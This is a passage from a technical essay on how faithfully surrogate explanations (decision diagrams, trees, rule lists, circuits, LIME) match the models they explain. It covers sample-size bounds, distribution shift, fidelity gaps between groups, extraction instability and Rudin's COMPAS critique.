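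Haussler mainly studied how many examples learning needs. Kearns and colleagues studied how much computation it takes, and gave strong evidence that agnostic learning is intractable even for simple classes, such as rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold together. The guarantee assumes that the search for a nearly optimal surrogate succeeds, but there may be no practical algorithm that can find one, even if 14,000 inputs contain enough information to identify it.

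### Decision diagrams for a runway monitor

*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) applied both bounds to explanations. Its surrogates are decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees, with a limited number of nodes and a fixed list of tests. Each diagram has a correctness score, the share of sampled inputs on which it matches the model, and an explainability score, which is higher for small diagrams and for tests the user prefers. The method finds every Pareto-optimal combination of scores, where no diagram improves on one score without losing on the other. It translates the search into a logical optimisation problem that a standard solver can solve exactly, so none of the disagreement on the sample comes from imperfect search.

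In one example, an aeroplane uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. A separate monitor decides from the time of day, the clouds and the plane's starting position whether to trust the camera system. The monitor is the model to be explained. It is itself a decision tree, with more than 800 nodes, trained on data from 200 simulated runs. Three of the resulting diagrams had these scores:

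| Correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.94 | 0.71 |

Torfah and colleagues regard the middle diagram as a healthy balance because it scores 4 points lower on correctness but 18 points higher on explainability than the most accurate of the three. Its rule is that the camera system can be trusted in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres.

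The sample-size bounds guarantee that a diagram is close to the best in its class. They write that this "does not necessarily mean it is very close to the black-box model", because how close the best diagram is to the model depends on the class. But in their experiments they assumed realizability. With ε = δ = 0.05, this gave sample sizes of 333 for the runway monitor, 365 for a network that predicts bank loans and 338 for one that predicts whether a theorem prover will solve a problem.

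The assumption is hard to believe for the runway monitor. The diagrams had at most seven nodes, and their tests divided the day into three periods, the clouds into six types and the starting position into four ranges. Each diagram therefore gives one answer for each of the 72 combinations, whereas the monitor's 800-node tree could divide time and position at whatever points fit its training data. The monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, so if 0.94 is the highest correctness that any diagram in the class can reach on the sample, no diagram in the class matches the monitor.

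Without the assumption, the same class would need nearly 14,000 samples for the same ε and δ. With 333 samples, the agnostic bound guarantees only that the chosen diagram is within about 32 percentage points of the best one. Using the larger sample would take much more computation, because the logical problem grows in proportion to the number of samples, and the solver already took more than six minutes to find some of the diagrams with 333. Testing a finished diagram takes much less computation, since about 3,000 fresh inputs would be enough to estimate its fidelity to within 2.5 percentage points without any further search. Torfah and colleagues drew their samples at random from the range of possible inputs, so even a precise score would measure fidelity on that distribution, not in the conditions in which planes actually taxi.

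Researchers have since applied such guarantees to decision trees fitted to the language model BERT and to finite automata fitted to sequence networks.

### What knowing the model adds

The bounds so far use only the model's outputs, but researchers who explain a network often have access to the whole network. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies how much this access helps. Distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it. In PAC-distillation, the algorithm receives the model f and random inputs from an unknown distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a surrogate whose disagreement rate is at most ε.

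Perfect distillation is possible when an algorithm can do this for every ε and δ and every distribution. If it is possible, and the inputs can be listed one after another, then

n = log(1/δ) / ε

inputs are enough, however large the class. For ε = δ = 0.05 this is 60, compared with 337 for learning from answers alone in a class of a million. The proof arranges the possible inputs in a growing series of finite sets. Perfect distillation implies that for each of these sets, some surrogate matches the model on all of it. The algorithm takes the smallest set that contains every sampled input and returns a surrogate that matches the model there. This surrogate can disagree with the model only outside the set. If more than a share ε of D lay outside, the probability that all n samples had fallen inside would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most δ.

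One of Boix-Adserà's examples shows that perfect distillation doesn't always require an exact match. The model outputs 0 for every whole number, and surrogate number i outputs 1 only for numbers above i. Every surrogate is wrong on infinitely many inputs, so the case is misspecified, but for any input distribution D, a large enough i makes the disagreement arbitrarily small. Boix-Adserà proves that when the number of possible inputs is finite, perfect distillation is possible only if the model's function is in the surrogate class, in which case it needs no samples. Images with a fixed number of pixels and texts of limited length form finite sets, so for most practical purposes the result covers only the realizable case.

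No comparable bound exists for agnostic distillation, in which the algorithm has to come within ε of the best surrogate. Boix-Adserà constructs a case with m pairs of inputs. The model outputs 0 on all of them, and each surrogate wrongly outputs 1 on exactly one member of every pair. The best surrogate errs on the rarer member of each pair. Knowing the model completely doesn't help the algorithm find this surrogate, because which member is rarer depends on the input distribution D. The algorithm has to learn this from samples, and for ε up to 0.01 it needs at least m/(20,000ε²) of them. At ε = 0.01 that is m/2, a quarter of the number of possible inputs. With infinitely many possible inputs, no finite sample is enough for some classes.

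This means that for some classes the number of test inputs has to grow with the size of the class. The bound of 14,000 for a class of a million surrogates still holds, since an algorithm that knows the model can ignore that knowledge and learn from the model's answers. Boix-Adserà also shows that an algorithm can discard any surrogate that makes all of another surrogate's errors and more. Sometimes this leaves a much simpler class that needs far fewer test inputs.

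Access to a network's internals can save computation as well. Boix-Adserà trained networks to reproduce random decision trees over 100 yes-or-no features, then used the networks' internal values to recover the trees. In five trials on the deepest trees, which had five levels of tests, the most thorough setting recovered a tree that matched the original on essentially all inputs four times and on 97% of inputs once. Because these networks had learned trees, the experiment shows that the method can find a good surrogate when one exists.

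### Checking explanations of single predictions

Local explanations raise a different difficulty, because each one applies only to a small region and most test inputs fall outside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an outside auditor who doesn't trust the provider of the explanations, such as a group of job applicants sharing the results they got from a company's screening software. The auditor sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and the explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor wants to know what share of these explanations have a rule that disagrees with the model on more than a chosen fraction of the region.

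To check a rule, the auditor needs other sampled inputs that fall in its region. If the region contains one input in a million, it takes a million samples on average to find each one, and about 60 million to conclude that the rule's disagreement rate is below 5%, even if every check finds agreement. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that pooling small amounts of evidence from many regions doesn't solve this problem in general. If the smallest region has probability λ, then for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the method fails at least a third of the time unless the sample size is roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample of about that order.

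With many features, the regions that explanations cover may have to be extremely small. In one example, inputs with d features lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. A linear rule can't follow the curve of the spheres. So if a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere covers a ball around that point, either it disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the region it covers, or that region has probability at most 3^(1−d), which is less than one in a billion with 20 features.

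Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations often cannot verify the explanations, and that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who could run the model on chosen inputs could generate as many inputs inside a region as necessary, and the bounds for a fixed surrogate would then apply there. But the result would describe the generated inputs, which may be unlike any that occur in D. They also stress that passing an audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust, because a rule can match the model throughout its region and still mislead people in other ways.

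### Estimating the class error

When people learn from real-world data, some of the remaining error may be noise that no class of formulas can remove, as when two patients have identical records but different outcomes. A deterministic network has no such noise, so it disagrees with a surrogate on a fixed set of inputs, and a rich enough class of formulas would eliminate those disagreements. For a learning method, these disagreements can be worse than random noise, because they may be concentrated in one kind of input instead of averaging out. The abstract of the talk *Agnostic Learning* accordingly describes the field as learning with "arbitrary or even adversarial noise".

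The class error is easier to estimate without noise. A learning curve shows how disagreement changes as the sample grows, both on the inputs used for fitting and on fresh ones. On the fitting inputs, the best-fitting surrogate does at least as well as g₀, so its observed disagreement is on average no higher than the class error. On fresh inputs, its expected disagreement is at least the class error, because no surrogate in the class does better than g₀ on D. In a finite class, the two curves approach the class error from opposite sides. If they level off together at 8%, the class error is about 8%.

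A single large sample can give useful limits. Suppose an exact search over 10,000 inputs finds that the best surrogate disagrees with the model on 6.0% of them, and that the same surrogate disagrees on 6.5% of 10,000 fresh inputs. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the surrogate g₀ because g₀ doesn't depend on the sample, and the margin is about 1.2 points at 95% confidence. The class error is therefore at least 4.8%. The same inequality, applied to the fresh inputs, shows that the class error is at most 7.7%. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The lower limit requires no allowance for the size of the class, but it is valid only if the search was exact, and it is useless if the sample is so small that some surrogate fits it perfectly.

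Fitting a larger class of explanations helps show how much of the disagreement a size limit causes. Take the model x² on [0, 1] again. The best single line has a mean squared error of 1/180. With a separate line for each half of the interval, the error falls to 1/2,880, and each further doubling of the number of pieces divides it by 16. Random noise in the outputs would eventually stop this decline. Torfah and colleagues' list of Pareto-optimal scores for their diagrams allows a similar comparison, since it gives the highest correctness available at each level of explainability.

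If a surrogate from a larger class matches the model much better on fresh inputs, the smaller surrogate disagrees with the model because of its size limit or a poor search within that limit. If the larger class does no better, it may have the wrong form or still be too small, as trees of 100 nodes would be for the earlier model with ten switches.

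## Agreement on inputs unlike those tested

A fidelity score applies to the tested distribution D, but people also use surrogates for other inputs, such as patients at a different hospital or new kinds of prompts. Let U be the distribution of the inputs in use, and let L_D(g) and L_U(g) be the shares of D and U on which the surrogate g disagrees with the model. Even if researchers know L_D(g) precisely, L_U(g) can be much higher or lower.

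### How far a score carries over

Suppose a hospital's model labels patients "high risk" if they smoke or are at least 50 years old, and the surrogate uses only the age rule. The two disagree about smokers under 50. If 2% of the tested patients smoke, and half of both smokers and nonsmokers are under 50, the surrogate disagrees with the model on 1% of patients and has 99% fidelity. At a clinic with the same mix of ages where 60% of patients smoke, the surrogate disagrees with the model on 30% of patients.

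There is a general limit on how much worse things can get. Write d(x) and u(x) for the probabilities of an input x under D and U, and w(x) = u(x)/d(x) for their ratio. Then

L_U(g) = Σ u(x)·[g(x) ≠ f(x)] = Σ w(x)·d(x)·[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ W · L_D(g),

where the square bracket is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 otherwise, and W is the largest value of w. In the example, w is 0.60/0.02 = 30 for smokers and 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, for everyone else. The bound is 30 × 1% = 30%, which is the actual rate because every disagreement concerns a smoker. If every disagreement had concerned a non-smoker instead, the rate at the clinic would be only 0.4%. So 99% fidelity at the hospital is compatible with anything from 70% to 99.6% at the clinic.

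The ratio also determines how many extra tests researchers need when they test on the wrong inputs. To show with 95% confidence that disagreement at the clinic is below 1%, they need about 300 tests without a disagreement if they use the clinic's patients. If they use the hospital's patients, they have to show that L_D(g) is below one thirtieth of 1%, which takes about 9,000 such tests.

Researchers who know w can do better by weighting each observed disagreement by w(x), which gives an unbiased estimate of L_U(g) as long as every input that can occur in U can also occur in D. One condition for correcting a biased sample, according to Mohri in *Advanced Machine Learning*, is that the same function labels both distributions. A surrogate's fidelity always meets it, because the same model labels both sets of inputs. But the estimate can be noisy. A sample of 3,000 hospital patients contains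 only about 60 smokers, so the 95% margin around the 30% figure would be about 11 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 3,000 clinic patients.

If some inputs in use can never occur in D, their ratio is infinite and the bound gives no limit. Tests on D establish nothing about those inputs, because for any surrogate, some possible model matches the real one on every input D can produce but contradicts the surrogate on all the others. Ruling out such a model requires an assumption about the functions themselves, such as a limit on how fast their outputs can change between nearby inputs. But if inputs that D cannot produce make up a share q of U, they can add at most q to the overall disagreement.

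A subset of D counts as a different distribution. If the subset makes up a share s of D, the ratio is 1/s inside it and zero outside. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* states that a circuit that is faithful on a task's distribution is also faithful, to the same tolerance, on any subset, including a single prompt. This is true if the tolerance applies to each prompt separately. If it applies to the average over D, the average disagreement on the subset can be up to 1/s times the tolerance.

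### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one distribution and then have to work on another, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user's email. Their bound doesn't use the ratio w. Instead, it compares the two distributions only on the sets of inputs where two members of the class can disagree. Applied to surrogates, it is

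L_U(g) ≤ L_D(g) + Δ + λ,

where

Δ = the largest value of |P_U[g′ ≠ g″] − P_D[g′ ≠ g″]| over all pairs g′, g″ in G,

λ = the smallest value of L_D(h) + L_U(h) over all h in G.

The term λ is the best joint error, which is the lowest combined disagreement that any single surrogate h can achieve on the two distributions.

1. Wherever g disagrees with f, either h disagrees with f or g disagrees with h. So L_U(g) ≤ L_U(h) + P_U[g ≠ h].
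2. Both g and h belong to G, so P_U[g ≠ h] ≤ P_D[g ≠ h] + Δ.
3. Wherever g disagrees with h, at least one of them disagrees with f. So P_D[g ≠ h] ≤ L_D(g) + L_D(h).

Adding these up gives the bound, because L_D(h) + L_U(h) = λ.

Misspecification enters through λ. If the model is in the class, h can be the model itself, and λ is zero for every pair of distributions. If the model is outside the class, λ is at least the sum of the two class errors, and it can be much larger because the same surrogate has to fit both distributions. With the model x², for example, one line fits [0, 1] well and another fits [−1, 0] well, but no line fits both well.

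In the smoking example, suppose G contains only rules about age. Any two such rules disagree on the same share of patients at the hospital and at the clinic, so Δ is zero. The best joint rule has its cut-off at 50, so λ is 1% + 30% = 31%. The bound is therefore 32%, nearly all of it from λ, which is close to the true 30%. Someone who compared the patients' ages at the two sites would find no difference and no reason to worry.

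If the class also allowed rules about smoking, it would contain the model and λ would be zero. But Δ would rise to 58%, because two rules could then differ on smokers alone, who make up 2% of hospital patients and 60% of clinic patients. So even when the class contains the model, a rule that agrees with it in tests may not agree with it in use. Further tests on hospital patients could still lead to the right rule, since some of them smoke, whereas no amount of testing could find an age rule that works at the clinic.

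Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate Δ from unlabelled inputs, with an added term for sampling error. This is useful in ordinary learning, where labels from the new distribution are scarce. Here the network supplies the labels, so anyone with a sample from U would do better to measure fidelity on it directly. The difficult case is when nobody knows in advance what inputs will come, and then neither Δ nor λ is known.

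### Simplified transformers on bracket languages

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how surrogates of trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 levels deep. Each network had two layers with one attention head per layer. They tested each network on predicting closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

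The networks seemed to solve the task in two stages, with the first layer computing how deeply nested each position was and the second finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket at the right depth. To find that bracket, the second layer's attention head compares a list of numbers at the current position (the query) with one at each earlier position (the key), and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways.

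- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most. The surrogate keeps only the top few and discards the rest.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the best-matching position instead of spreading some of it over others.

The first two methods used 1,000 training strings to find the directions or groups, while one-hot attention needed no data. With four dimensions, the surrogate matched nearly all of the network's predictions on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with other bracket types. On new patterns, the network remained almost perfectly accurate, but the surrogate often made different predictions. Clustering caused a similar loss of fidelity. Anyone relying on these surrogates would have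 underestimated how well the network generalizes.

The surrogate with one-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. It was faithful on both familiar and new patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than those in training, so fidelity on one kind of new input didn't guarantee fidelity on another. On those deeper strings, the network was right about 75% of the time and the surrogate slightly more often. In some cases the network gave most attention to the correct bracket but got the answer wrong because of the attention it gave to other positions, which the surrogate removes.

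The errors suggest that the low-dimensional surrogates kept a coarse feature, whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but blurred the exact depth. Coarse information is often enough on familiar strings but fails on harder ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for which this kind of loss would be severe. The network had learned to compute an easy feature and a hard one perfectly on new data, but the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. A method that keeps the directions with the most variance will tend to drop the hard feature, even though the network depends on it just as much.

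Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions and made each surrogate by reducing the dimensions of one attention head. The surrogates matched the networks more closely on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Simplifying one head, which seemed to copy earlier names, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

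Some changes of input produced no visible gap. There was none on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps predict which bracket comes next. There was also none in a test where networks had to use a familiar verb in new combinations. All the networks were small, and each surrogate simplified only one component. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

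### Later work on larger models

Later studies have tested other kinds of explanation, mostly on larger networks. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, looked at sparse autoencoders and transcoders. These surrogates reproduce the values inside a network as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In a small network, the surrogate's error rose steadily as the inputs moved further from those used to fit it. Lim and colleagues split this error into two parts. One part comes from fitting the surrogate on the old inputs. The other would remain with any dictionary of the same dimension, and corresponds to the class error on the new inputs.

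One remedy is to adjust the dictionary using about 2,000 unlabelled internal values from the new inputs. In GPT-2 Small, on prompts designed to induce false answers, replacing a layer's output with the original transcoder's version changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047, and the adjustment cut this to 0.0014. In Pythia-1.4B, which is about ten times larger, the figure fell only from 0.035 to 0.028. These comparisons measure how much the adjustment helps, but they don't show how much fidelity the original transcoder lost when the inputs changed.

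Circuits can also fail on inputs that people would regard as the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits for several versions of four tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and tested each circuit on the other versions. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found with questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A transfer counted as a failure whenever the shortfall exceeded the estimated noise, so some failures may have been much smaller than this one.

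Some other changes do little harm. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varied how common the words were in a copying task and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits found with rare words contained different connections from those found with common words, but both kinds of circuit worked about equally well on rare and common words. In all but the smallest model, most of the circuits shared a core that recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A copying rule depends on where a word occurred, not how common it is, so this change plausibly mattered less than moving the queried object to the end of a list.

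Studies of generalization don't always measure fidelity. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) designed circuits that stay the same when a few of the images used to find them change. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, these circuits identified 94% of images correctly, compared with 7% for the full network. The paper presents this as better generalization, but the circuits must have disagreed with the network on at least 87% of the images, so they are poor guides to what it does there. The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because each circuit was found for one class of object and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output that class would score 100%.

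In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used interventions on familiar inputs to find internal values that a language model relies on, such as whether an item's price falls within a stated range. They then tried to predict whether the model would answer correctly on changed inputs, such as prices with lira signs instead of dollar signs. Their best method copies the internal value from the new input into runs on familiar inputs and checks whether the same answer follows. It improved a standard measure of prediction quality by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods. The method predicts whether the model's answer is correct, not what the answer is, and it checks the mechanism on each new input rather than assuming that a score on familiar inputs still applies.

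### Fidelity gaps between groups of people

A surrogate's average fidelity can hide lower fidelity for some groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), using four datasets: income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. They explained neural networks and logistic regressions (linear formulas that output probabilities) with LIME and three other methods. The local explanations had overall fidelity above 85%. The table shows two fidelity gaps for LIME's explanations of the neural networks, in percentage points.

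| Dataset | Groups | Worst group below average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 5 racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Income | 2 sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Reoffending | 2 racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Intensive care | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The larger group sometimes got the worse explanations. In the income data, the overall average fidelity is closer to that of the lower-fidelity group, which implies that this group made up about two thirds of the people. Gaps between groups were much smaller for logistic regression, at most 2.4 points with LIME, probably because LIME's linear formulas suit a linear model better. For both local methods, explanations with fewer features had larger gaps. In these cases, fidelity seems to differ more between groups when the class of explanations is further from the model.

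Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that a surrogate's estimate of the gap between two groups' rates of positive outputs is off by the difference between its average errors on the groups. If it predicts "will pass" 4 percentage points too often for one group and 3 points too rarely for the other, its estimate is off by 7 points. An unfair model can therefore look fair through its surrogate, or the reverse. Fitting LIME with extra weight on examples it had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. Giving each group equal weight when fitting decision trees mostly didn't help.

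*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same two measures to investigate where such gaps come from. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) finds one source in a different setting, explanations written by language models. These models made errors on certain feature values regardless of the person's group, but those values were more common in some groups. Similarly, the surrogate in the smoking example ignores smoking for everyone, so it makes more errors for whichever group smokes more.

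### Surrogates meant for a stated range

One could reply that nobody should expect a surrogate to work everywhere. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that LIME's surrogates are not meant to describe the model's general behaviour. Faulting such a surrogate for failing far from the input it explains would be unfair, as would faulting one-hot attention for failing on deep nesting if its users had limited it to 10 levels.

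The reply is sound if users can tell whether an input is in the range, but that is often hard. Knowing the task isn't enough, since questions about the first and the eighth object belong to the same task. For LIME, the range depends on how the method draws and weights its examples. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME variants, describes fidelity and locality as closely linked, and lists poor sampling as one reason a surrogate may fail to match the model. An explanation limited to a narrow range also can't serve one of the main purposes of explanation, which Friedman and colleagues describe as predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

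Even within the tested range, a surrogate can have high average fidelity and be wrong about an entire group, as the hospital's surrogate was about young smokers. Rai and colleagues propose sorting a task's inputs into groups that seem to use similar parts of the network and finding a separate circuit for each group. It is simpler to keep one surrogate and report its fidelity separately for each region of the range. If disagreement is below 1% in every region, it is below 1% for any mixture of the regions, provided that the distribution of inputs within each region stays the same. With ten regions, 95% confidence that all ten limits hold requires about 530 tests per region with no disagreements.

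The choice of regions matters as much as the number of tests. If the hospital divided its patients into smokers and non-smokers, it would find 50% disagreement among smokers, and the clinic could use that to work out its own rate of 30%. If the hospital divided them by age instead, it would find only 2% disagreement among patients under 50, but the clinic's rate for that age group would be 60%.

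## Rules and decision trees fitted to networks

A decision tree sorts inputs into regions and gives one answer in each, so researchers can measure its fidelity region by region. Each region corresponds to a leaf of the tree, and the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to that leaf form a rule. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about such rules, gives each leaf of a surrogate tree its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the model gives the same answer as the tree for inputs in that leaf.

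### Extraction by querying

Like TREPAN, most methods run the model on generated inputs, such as real records with slight random changes, and build the tree from the top down. They try every test allowed at the top of the tree, such as "is the patient over 60?", and keep the one that best separates the model's outputs. A common measure of separation is the Gini index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of inputs in a branch that the model puts in class i. It is zero when all inputs in the branch get the same class. The methods repeat this search in each branch until the tree reaches its size limit or matches the model closely enough. Because they choose each test without considering later tests, they can miss the best tree.

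Rule lists come from the same kind of querying. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) gives an example for the risk that a breast tumour is malignant. The risk is 90% if the margin is ill-defined and the patient is at least 60; otherwise 82% if the shape is irregular; otherwise 45% if the margin is spiculated (spiky); and otherwise 6%.

A single rule can also explain one prediction. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, point out that a rule that is never wrong where it applies may need too many conditions for people to follow. They therefore allow at most k conditions and use a constraint solver to find the rule with the fewest errors on sampled inputs. Often no rule that short matches the model, so their guarantee is agnostic, meaning that it compares the rule's error with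 that of the best rule of the allowed length.

### What a depth limit leaves out

A tree of depth d tests at most d conditions on any input. Suppose a model flags a patient when at least two of three signs, A, B and C, are present, and all eight combinations are equally common. A tree that tests only for A gives a different answer from the model when A is present alone and when B and C are present without A. These are two of the eight combinations, so the tree's class error is 25%.

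Increasing the tree's depth from 1 to 2 leaves the class error at 25%. If A is present and B is absent, the correct class depends on C, so any prediction the tree makes from A and B alone is wrong half the time. At depth 3, the error falls to zero. Someone who compared only depths 1 and 2 might wrongly conclude that trees were unsuitable for this model.

The depth limit also creates ties. Trees that test only A, only B or only C all have 75% fidelity. Each tree suggests that the model relies on one sign, although the model gives all three equal weight.

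### A faithful rule about the wrong feature

A surrogate with high fidelity can still give the wrong reason for a model's output. Suppose a model uses only feature A, and outputs 1 if A is present and 0 otherwise. Feature B equals A on 98% of inputs, and the explanation class contains only rules about B, perhaps because the analyst has no record of A. The best surrogate is "output 1 if B is present", which matches the model on 98% of inputs even though the model doesn't use B.

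| A | B | Share of inputs | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| absent | absent | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| present | absent | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| absent | present | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The surrogate has 98% fidelity, compared with 50% for a constant answer, but the model never reads B. More tests on the same distribution would only measure the 98% more precisely.

Changing B while holding A fixed exposes the error. This always changes the surrogate's output but never the model's. On the altered inputs, B equals A only 2% of the time, so fidelity falls from 98% to 2%. The test requires running the model on chosen inputs, but not access to its internals. It should cover both values of A, because if a model outputs 1 when either feature is present, changing B would also have no effect on its output whenever A was present.

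If the class also allows rules about A, the correct rule has 100% fidelity, but a small sample may not reveal the difference. The probability that A and B agree on all of 100 random inputs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 230 inputs, it is about 1%.

This can matter even when features aren't near-copies of each other. Chlenski and colleagues concluded that which parts of an input matter can differ even between language models with similar internal mechanisms.

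### Many trees with nearly the same fidelity

Many different surrogates can be almost equally faithful, partly because features can be redundant and there are so many candidate trees. With 30 features, there are 30⁷, or about 22 billion, ways to assign a feature to each of the seven tests in a full tree of depth 3.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best, and traces the underlying idea to Leo Breiman. Models in the set may explain the same prediction differently. The term usually refers to models fitted to data, but it also applies to surrogates fitted to a model. In the example above, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the set includes both the rule about A and the rule about B.

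High fidelity limits how often two surrogates can disagree on the tested distribution. If each has 95% fidelity, they give different answers on at most 10% of inputs. Fidelity does not limit how much they can differ in the features they use or in their answers to inputs outside that distribution.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, studied the instability of extracted trees. A slight change in the generated inputs can change a test near the top of the tree, and with it everything below. Before each split, their method checks whether a fresh sample would probably lead to the same choice, and generates more inputs if not. In a simulation, five-level trees agreed with the random forests they explained on about 95% of new inputs. Raising the cap on generated inputs hardly changed this agreement, but it did affect the trees' structure. In 100 extractions from one fixed forest,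 the method produced the same structure every time only when each split could use up to a million inputs.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) compared whole surrogates instead of single splits. They extracted surrogates from the same random forest 100 times and counted two as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, ignoring cut-offs. Trees had at most three levels and lists at most three rules. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared, first with 1,000 generated inputs and then with as many as their method required, up to 100,000.

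| Data | Surrogate | 1,000 inputs | More inputs as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Mammography | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography | Rule list | 21% | 94% |

On the breast cancer data, the most common tree split first on the radius of the cell nuclei, and one of the next most common split first on their perimeter. These two features carry nearly the same information, so the choice between them often depended on chance.

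Telling close rivals apart takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a new sample would favour the same surrogate, Zhou and colleagues need

n > 2 × 1.645² × σ² / d²,

where d is the gap in average loss and σ² is the variance of the difference in loss on single inputs. Suppose two trees give different answers on 4% of inputs, and one has 0.1 percentage points higher fidelity. Then σ² is about 0.04, and n is about 216,000. With a gap of 1 point, about 2,200 inputs would be enough. At depth 7 on the breast cancer data, so many trees performed similarly that the method no longer made the structure more stable.

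Both studies explained random forests, but extraction uses only a model's outputs, so the same difficulty can arise with networks. Stability doesn't show that the selected tree gives the right reasons either. If the method couldn't use rules about A, it would select the rule about B every time with enough inputs.

An alternative is to report what the near-best surrogates have in common. Vidal and Ferry describe algorithms that list all near-best small trees, and others that compute the range of a property, such as a fairness measure, across the set without listing its members. If a feature appears in only some near-best surrogates, fidelity alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

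### Rudin's objection and the COMPAS dispute

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would equal the model, and the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot trust it without knowing which cases those are. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can understand directly, and argues that they are often just as accurate on structured data with meaningful features.

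Rudin considers a second problem more important, which is that a surrogate can behave almost exactly like the model while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores, found that the formula depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS did too. According to Rudin, COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

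A linear formula could mislead in this way even in a simple case. Suppose a score is x², where x is a measure of age, regardless of group. In the first group, half the people have x = 0 and half have x = 2, while everyone in the second group has x = 1. The formula "2x, minus 1 for members of the second group" gives everyone the correct score because the group term corrects for the curve that a straight line can't represent. Changing a person's group while keeping x fixed would show that the score ignores group, but outsiders with only a list of past scores can't run that test. The example shows that ProPublica's inference was unsafe, but it doesn't establish whether COMPAS uses race.

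Part of Rudin's argument is weaker when users can query the model, because they can check whether the surrogate agrees with it on a particular case. The 10% of cases where the two disagree need not stay hidden. But agreement on a case doesn't establish that the surrogate gives the model's reason, as the rule about B shows.

A stronger reply is that some audits concern only a model's behaviour. Suppose A is living in a certain district, B is membership of a minority group, and the model rejects applicants who live in that district. The rule "reject members of the group" names the wrong input, but it matches the model's decisions in 98% of cases, which is what someone looking for unequal outcomes needs to know. The rule would mislead someone trying to fix the model, because removing B from the inputs would not change any decisions. Rudin accepts that many explanation methods produce useful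 "summary statistics of predictions" and proposes calling these summaries or trends instead of explanations.

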